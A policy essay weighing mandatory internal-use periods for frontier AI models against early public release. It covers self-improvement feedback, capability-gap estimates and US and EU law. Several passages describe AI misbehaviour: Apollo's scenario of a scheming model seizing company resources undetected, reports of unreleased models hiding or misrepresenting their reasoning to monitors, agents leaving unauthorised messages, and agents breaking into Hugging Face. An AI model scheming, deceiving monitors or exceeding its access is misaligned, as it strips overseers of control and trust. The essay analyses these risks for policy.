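In the only recorded case of outsiders getting into a restricted model, they were able to use the model but did not get its weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos and was using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, about six weeks after staff first received an early version. Sharing a model with even a few trusted partners may give outsiders more ways in than several more weeks of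 staff use would.

The danger from insiders depends on which version of the rule a legislator chooses. If the rule sets a minimum number of weeks, Larch could limit Heron to a few dozen vetted people. A usage quota would reward Larch for opening Heron to all 3,000 employees and running as many agents as possible, which gives insiders and the agents more opportunities to do harm. If the period starts when staff first get Heron, Larch has a reason to hand it over early, before it has finished checking whether Heron is safe to use internally.

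## Would a longer internal period widen the gap with public models?

A compulsory internal period widens the gap only if it delays a model's release. The gap then grows by however much the developer's models improve during the delay, so the effect is larger when progress is faster. At Anthropic, the pace of improvement seems to have roughly doubled since late 2025, probably in large part because the company's own models now do much of the research.

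### How a model helps to build its successor

Once Larch's researchers have Heron, they use it to write code for their experiments, monitor training runs overnight and work out why a run crashed. They can run more experiments each month, so the next model arrives sooner or is better. That model is a more useful assistant, so the one after it arrives sooner still. The advanced form of this loop, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

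Larch therefore works on Heron's replacement during every week it keeps Heron internal. But its researchers will keep using Heron after the release, so an eight-week minimum doesn't give them any more time with it. The minimum only delays access for customers and rival developers while that work continues. Without the delay, rivals' engineers could use Heron in their own work sooner.

Several things limit the loop. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes research as a chain of steps: designing an improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fitting the successful ideas into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. As agents take over the work that is easiest to automate, the rest takes up more of the researchers' time. Experiments also need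 computing power, and a better assistant doesn't supply more of it.

### Apollo Research's scenario

In their 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues describe how this loop could end with a company losing control of its own model. In outline, the scenario goes like this:

1. A developer builds a model that is good at AI research. Researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff, so it puts the model to work on research before anything else.
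2. The developer with the best model now improves fastest, and its lead grows. To protect the lead, it cuts back on releases.
3. Without the company's knowledge, the model is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of its own.
4. The company hands the model more and more of the research process, perhaps including the work of its safety researchers.
5. Through that work, the model gains access to more of the company's resources and uses them for its own goals, and nobody detects or stops it.

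Developers already use their best models for research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also has an internal model, known only as Model 2, that it has no plans to release. This doesn't mean Anthropic is holding the model back to stay ahead. Concern about scheming is more speculative, since OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents found no coherent scheming in real sessions.

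A few more weeks before release would change little in this scenario, because the research work continues afterwards.

The primer's other scenario could happen even with an aligned model. If AI research inside one company speeds up enough, the company could gain a great deal of economic and political power before anyone outside notices. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. The gap itself is the danger in this scenario, so it matters how large it is and how fast it could grow.

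### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of the loop comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. These details and the estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic had invited METR in, and during the work Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

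METR relied publicly on one main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were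 nearer 1.3 or 3. Research with vague goals may have sped up less.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would bring it to about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

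A good rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which case its faster pace of improvement needn't keep rising as the models get better at research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also doubled once, about a year later.

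The published scores can't settle this. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the change to a single jump when Mythos arrived. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

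The size of the gap depends more on how fast Anthropic is progressing than on why. A two-month delay leaves the public two months behind Anthropic, whether the progress comes from Claude or a new training method. But the cause affects how much progress two months will bring next year.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in this assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

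A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how good the training methods are. Researchers improve only the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, a simple economic model says that

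rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

To multiply the left side by two or three without extra compute, the company has to multiply labour by the square of that number, which is four to nine. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. She calls this very uncertain. Ten times the labour would give each researcher the equivalent of ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

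Anthropic's staff informally report an even larger gain, about twelvefold. Such reports deserve some suspicion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

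The amount of code gives a lower figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, a company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said its research was much faster with AI's help, though not yet twice as fast.

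*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the version it kept private. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. When METR did its own calculation with the private figures, one leading indicator came out at 1.97, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

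METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had.

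The difference is a few percent, and nobody can measure the pace of progress that precisely. It still matters for an internal-use requirement, because a regulator that wanted to know how much the public would lose from a delay would probably have to get the pace from the developer.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title as the September one, estimates how often the company's agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures and the ones that follow are in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

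Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The agents' success rates also vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

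OpenAI's researchers use frontier systems heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though running time doesn't measure useful output. In a survey of 101 people about a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to frontier agents.

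The staff OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, Codex has begun to contribute some of the ideas as well as code.

This evidence shows that the loop exists at more than one company. It doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, so it can't confirm METR's figure for Anthropic.

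### How large is the gap now?

METR's chart of AECI scores gives a rough measure of the gap at Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another set of LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) reads the current trend as 29 points a year. Two of the unreleased models on the chart have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from the public models' scores by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at that rate.

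These pairs probably understate the usual gap. dprkay takes the shared dates to mean that each pair consists of two versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison would miss the weeks when staff have a new generation and customers don't. Jacob Brinton's calculation from the same chart, also from November 2026, gives an average gap of about 5 points, or about two months of progress at 29 points a year. This average is rough because it depends on which public model is compared with each internal one and on whether models that will never go on sale are counted. Still, it is plausible. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company's security partners did, and six weeks of progress at that rate comes to 3.3 points.

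An average also doesn't show how much the gap changes from week to week. Suppose Larch finishes a new model every 13 weeks, each 7 points better than the last, and gives it to staff six weeks before customers. The gap is 7 points for those six weeks and zero for the next seven, an average of 3.2 points. Someone who measured it the day after a release would conclude that Larch had no better model in internal use.

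Two months is therefore a reasonable estimate for Anthropic, though the margin of error is wide. There is no comparable public chart of other developers' unreleased models.

### The arithmetic of delay

If a developer's models improve at a steady pace, extra delay adds to the average gap as follows:

added gap = pace × extra delay

dprkay puts the slope for Anthropic's Mythos models at 27 to 29 points a year. At 28 points a year, two extra months add 28 × 2/12, or about 4.7 points. That would roughly double Brinton's average.

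The extra delay is how much the minimum exceeds the time the developer would have spent using the model internally anyway. If Larch already uses its models internally for six weeks, a four-week minimum adds no delay. The table shows longer minimums for the same company at 28 and 15 points a year. The lower rate is roughly Anthropic's pace before the acceleration.

| Minimum internal period | Extra delay | Added gap at 28 points a year | Added gap at 15 points a year |
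|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | None | 0 | 0 |
| 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 26 weeks | 20 weeks | 10.8 points | 5.8 points |

An eight-week minimum would barely affect a company like this one. A six-month minimum would leave its customers about four and a half months further behind its staff than they are now. For a developer that releases its models almost as soon as staff have them, even eight weeks would add 4.3 points to the gap at the faster pace. The effect of exit criteria is harder to calculate because nobody knows beforehand how long a model will take to meet them.

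The arithmetic assumes a steady pace, but the worry about the loop is that the pace will rise. Over a short delay this makes little difference. If Larch's pace starts at 28 points a year and doubles over twelve months, a two-month delay adds 4.9 points instead of 4.7. But a year later, the same delay adds about 9.9. If a law fixes the delay in weeks, the resulting capability gap could therefore grow every year without any change to the law.

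Some forecasters expect the pace to rise very quickly. Lifland and colleagues now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They changed their view mainly because of METR's report. Three months earlier, in August, even the most aggressive version of their model implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026. After such a large error, the new forecast could also be wrong, in either direction. If it is right, though, a two-month delay in late 2027 could mean that developers have internal models far more capable than any the public can use.

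### If the rule barred AI research

A legislator could try to keep the internal period but prevent the feedback by letting Larch's lawyers and product engineers use Heron while barring its use for AI research until release. Heron would then contribute nothing to its successor during those weeks.

A short ban on using Heron internally would do little to limit the gap with public models, because Larch's researchers would keep using Heron's predecessor. Suppose Larch's models improve by 30 points a year with Heron's help and by 27 with the older model's. An eight-week ban would then reduce their improvement by less than half a point.

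OpenAI saw some substitution of this kind in August. After early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning jobs it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures measure chip use rather than progress, and they concern experiments on Astra rather than research that Astra carried out. Still, they suggest that restricting one model mostly moves the work to others. For the same reason, if a minimum period delayed Heron's release, Larch would probably use the chips meant for serving Heron's customers for research instead, so a requirement without a bar could speed up the loop slightly.

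A bar on research would also leave some of the model's behavior untested during the trial. Larch could spend eight weeks watching Heron read contracts and repair the billing system, and learn very little about how it behaves when it works on the code that trains its successor. In Apollo Research's scenario, a scheming model gains its power through that work, and Larch's staff wouldn't see Heron do it until after the public had access to the model.

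## Should public release come before internal use for AI research?

The opposite of an internal-use requirement would make Larch release Heron to the public before its researchers could use it to build a successor. Larch's lawyers and product engineers could still use Heron before its release, because people who favour this order worry mainly about internal use that shapes the next model.

### The argument against waiting

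The fullest case for this order is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The danger it addresses is an AI takeover, either for aims that no human holds or on behalf of a few people. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A developer uses one model to do much of the work of building the next. The aims of the model that does the research largely determine the aims of its successors.
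2. Eventually one of those successors is capable of taking over. If its aims are bad, the mistake happened earlier, when the developer handed the research to a misaligned model.
3. A safety check just before that successor's release comes too late. The model might fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would push the developer to release it anyway. It could also escape, or someone could steal its weights.
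4. Meanwhile, each delay leaves the public and most of government further behind the company's best model, and puts more power in the company's hands.
5. So a developer shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal deployment.

The argument depends most on its first premise, which also has the least evidence behind it. The essay illustrates this premise with *AI 2027*, in which a model called Agent-4 takes over all AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5, to which company and government leaders soon defer. The scenario shows how bad aims could pass from one model to the next, but not how likely that is. People at Larch would still choose some of the training data and read some of the test results for Heron's successor, and the more they check, the less Heron's own aims should matter. The essay's preference for public release before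 research use applies only to models that can do all or nearly all of the research themselves.

If the first three premises are right, they support checking Heron before Larch's researchers use it, which a pre-internal assessment does. They don't show that the public should have Heron. The case for public release depends on the fourth premise.

### Power and public awareness

In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving. Everyone else uses models that are months behind, which is partly why nobody acts in time. The essay argues that people understand what AI can do, and prepare for it, largely by using it. Releasing models publicly first would also give outside researchers better models to study and to use for safety work. Giving the model only to selected researchers, officials and businesses would provide some of these benefits but probably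 not most of them, according to the essay.

The premise is also about power. Executives who want to do something illegal today usually need many employees to go along with it, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. If copies of a model do the work, far fewer people can object. Public release gives competitors, officials and critics a model of comparable quality, but Larch would still own the data centres and could run far more copies of Heron than almost anyone else could afford.

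People with very different views on AI share this concern. *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that policymakers may lose sight of the most important systems. Matthew Petti, who is sceptical of fears about superintelligence, argued in Reason magazine in September 2026 that the safety movement is pushing to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He thinks the public would then have neither an understanding of AI nor the technology to defend itself.

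The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow if nobody intervenes, because a release takes a lot of work that contributes nothing to research, such as building filters, arranging cloud partnerships and teaching the model to design slides. Releases may also become unpopular once models can replace office workers. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel citing an estimate from a leaked investment fund letter that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. A company that depends less on customers loses less by keeping its best model from them.

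### Stricter versions

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposed a broader rule in November 2026, under which developers could use only publicly released models for their internal research, regardless of how much of that research a model can do. He thinks the lag between internal and public models hides progress and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. His rule would be clear and would leave developers their revenue, and he thinks it would let the United States keep its lead over China. He concedes that it wouldn't slow AI development enough by itself.

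A week later, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A developer would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei's proposal doesn't require the public to have the model during the wait. Patel's amendment would, so no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days.

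For Heron, which finished training on 1 March and which Larch would release on 1 June, the rules give these dates:

| Rule | Earliest use of Heron for AI research |
|---|---|
| Larch's own plan | 1 April |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 15 March |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | 30 April to 30 May |
| Brinton's rule | 1 June |
| Patel's amendment | 30 August |

The 14-day wait would have no effect on Larch, which already keeps Heron in a sandbox for a month.

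Longer waits slow research less than one might expect, because researchers keep using the best model available to them. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project similarly projects, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same group's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

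Tying research to release would also mean that each week of testing before Heron's release delayed Larch's research as well as its sales. Larch would have more reason to finish Heron's safeguards, but also more reason to declare them finished too early. A minimum period of internal use would limit that temptation. The two rules are compatible because staff could use Heron for contracts and billing for eight weeks before the public release, and Larch's researchers could start using it afterward.

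### Misuse by outsiders

The most obvious objection to early release is that it gives Heron to people who want to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delaying a dangerous model probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. Over one to five years, it finds the effect unclear, because public release also shows people what the risks are and equips more defenders. Over longer periods, it argues that delay is probably harmful, because the worst weapons may be ones that a future superintelligence invents, and defence against those would depend on how well society had handled AI in general.

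The type of misuse matters too. The essay suggests that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. But a developer can make its model refuse dangerous biology questions without hurting defenders much. That is harder in cybersecurity, where someone repairing a system needs to find the same flaws as someone breaking into it.

The essay also considers keeping public models permanently well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have stronger models than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years. But it would cost developers a lot of money and take discipline, and if the public models later improved in one big jump, society might be less ready than if it had seen each step.

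The essay tentatively holds that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos Preview soon after training, since the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) gives this view some support by reporting that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced it, so Aisle's result doesn't show that the cheaper models could have found the same flaws first.

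Patel has a different reply to the misuse objection. If Larch can't trust its safeguards against a stranger asking about bioweapons, he argues, it certainly can't trust them to catch agents tampering with the next model. He compares keeping such a model for research to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. He also claims that the problems a developer must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

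The slogan in Brinton's title, that a model unsafe for the public is unsafe for AI research, holds much better for misalignment than for misuse. Misuse needs a malicious user, and Heron could be well aligned and still be easy to trick. Such a model would be dangerous in public but fairly safe with Larch's researchers, who don't want to make a pathogen. However, a monitor that misses obvious misuse will probably miss subtle sabotage too.

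### Rivals and open weights

Larch's competitors would be among Heron's first customers. They could use it for their own research or train their models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay says this is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it speeds up everyone's research and reduces the leader's advantage, but its author guesses that the benefits are greater. Developers take the threat seriously. According to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025 because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

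A developer could make the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do, according to the essay. Patel would allow this. Under his amendment, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for research once Fable 5, its more restricted counterpart, had been public for long enough. But the restriction wouldn't stop distillation, because a rival can learn from answers to ordinary questions. It would also make the public trial less informative, since the public would never see Heron work on AI research.

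A mistaken release is more serious if the weights are downloadable, because Larch couldn't recall them. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that today's models will be trivial to jailbreak in 2035, when their knowledge of biology may be as deadly as it is now. Supporters of early release can answer that public release needn't include the weights, and Patel's and Brinton's rules don't require developers to release them.

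danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, who works for a company that serves such models, points out that current ones can't improve themselves and that smaller developers lack the computing power to use them that way. This is a reasonable answer to fears of recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't address biological weapons.

Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, but not of internal models. Gold expects this to slow the AI race. Without a rule like Brinton's, the law would also give companies a strong reason to keep their best models internal.

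### Learning about a model in-house

Releasing a model early might prevent its developer from first assessing the model's alignment in-house. The essay accepts that this consideration "carries some force", but says it would be better for developers to try models in lower-stakes settings before using them for AI research. By that standard, eight weeks of reading contracts is a sensible start, and this internal use is consistent with the essay's main argument as long as Larch does not let Heron work on its successor.

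The value of in-house study also depends on the precautions around it. Gioino reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies had often not deployed safeguards on their internal models.

Months of public use would add many more users and kinds of task. AdamYedidia, who moved a long way towards supporting the release of powerful models because of Patel's essay, still doubts that a trouble-free release would be much evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. The doubt is justified, since a scheming model would have little to gain from misbehaving in front of millions of customers and much more to gain from misbehaving inside the company that trains its successor. The same problem affects eight weeks of contract work.

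### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Some employees think the companies should stop training new frontier models.

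Their fears concern control as well as misuse. The sources said that the unreleased models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. One of these models, a research version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Another proposal is for the companies to sell specific products that use such models for science or business, while keeping the models themselves internal.

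These reasons don't support keeping the models internal. If a company can't control a model in its own tests, restricting it to staff still keeps it close to the company's code, weights and training systems. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company told Mills that its responsibility begins during training and includes its own use of a model, and that it might slow down or hold a model back even to its own disadvantage. It had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

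On 30 November, six days after the Axios report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's 14-day wait could grow over time. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic could start using a new Claude model to develop its successor in the third week, before releasing the model to the public. Brinton and Patel want to forbid this kind of internal use before public release.

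### OpenAI's older case for gradual release

OpenAI made a safety argument for early public release long before this dispute. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence would be better than a sudden one. He argued that releasing a series of steadily stronger systems would give people and governments time to understand them, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. He also expected OpenAI to learn from real use what its own tests couldn't show. Altman added that OpenAI would change its plans if release began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious people or accelerating an unsafe race.

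OpenAI still acts on part of this argument. It released GPT-6 to everyone in October 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it never intended to release some of its strongest research models. Gradual release prepares society only if the public sees each large step. When a developer withholds some of its most capable models, people experience a smoother transition than the one that is happening.

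### Which harm is greater?

The right order depends on whether delaying public release lowers the overall risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer, Larch, keeps its model Heron from the public for two extra months. If this lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by outsiders by 0.2 percentage points and raises the chance of one that starts inside Larch by 0.1 points, Larch should wait. If it raises the internal risk by 0.4 points instead, Larch should release Heron to the public before giving it to its researchers. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and both would change with each new model.

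At present there is more evidence of misuse by criminals and suspected state groups than of scheming by models. If a model is very good at hacking but still needs people for much of its research, it is probably better to use it internally and give defenders early access before releasing it publicly.

That conclusion gets weaker as models take over more of the research. To learn how readily aims pass from one model to the next, researchers could plant a flaw in a small model, let it help train a successor under ordinary human review, and measure how often the successor had the same flaw. If it usually did, the case for keeping new models out of AI research would be much stronger, whether or not they had been released to the public.

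A future Heron might be able both to help make a pathogen and to build its successor alone. Changing the order of release wouldn't make that model safe. The essay suggests that such a model might be too dangerous even to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

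## What does the law already require?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to use a model internally before releasing it. A developer could finish training a model on Monday and sell it on Tuesday without breaking the frontier AI laws of California, New York or the EU, provided it had assessed the risks and published the required documents. These laws treat internal use almost entirely as a source of risk. Developers have to explain how they manage that risk, report on it periodically and disclose some accidents.

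### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The provisions described here are from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

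SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Staff use is therefore not deployment. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count either, as when OpenAI gave METR three weeks of access to GPT-5. Larch's limited release in May probably does count, because the ten security firms will use Heron to search their own software for flaws.

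A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model, so Larch's report would be due in May rather than June. The report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to disclose how long staff used the model or what went wrong during that use.

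Separate duties cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and how the developer reviews its safeguards before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

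Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Some models are used internally for less than three months before release. If Larch's summaries are due at the end of March and the end of June, it can give Heron to staff on 1 April and release it to the public on 1 June, before a summary covering it is due.

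An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments of internal models. An amendment replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists that amendment among several that weakened the bill. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign state copied Heron's weights, Larch would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't clearly qualify either, since it injured nobody and seems to have done far less than a billion dollars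 of damage. The Act also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could disagree about whether agents leaving each other unauthorised messages met that description.

SB 53 offers one way to make a period of internal use binding, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If Larch's framework promised eight weeks of staff use before every release, the Act would oblige Larch to keep that promise. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that there is no minimum standard for what a framework promises. Larch may also change its framework at any time and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could drop the eight weeks, release Heron the next day and explain the change a month later.

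### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the current version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of California's wording, including the definition of "deploy" and the provisions on the framework, the transparency report and the quarterly summaries.

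New York is stricter about incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. To use a different schedule for its summaries, a developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it can choose a reasonable schedule itself. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

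A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. After Larch files, the office may still not know that Heron exists.

The office may make rules that add reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask developers when their staff first had access to each model, which would fill many gaps in the public record of internal use. A compulsory period of internal use would probably need a new statute, because the office's power is to implement the Act, which contains no such period.

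California's SB 53 gives more protection to employees who report problems than New York's RAISE Act does. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on critical safety risks, with monthly updates on the investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent requirement.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states.

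### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Act doesn't expressly mention internal deployment. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out the arguments on both sides, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises that paper.

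The main argument that the Act covers internal use is that it applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". If Larch gave staff in a Dublin office access to Heron, it would arguably have put Heron into service there.

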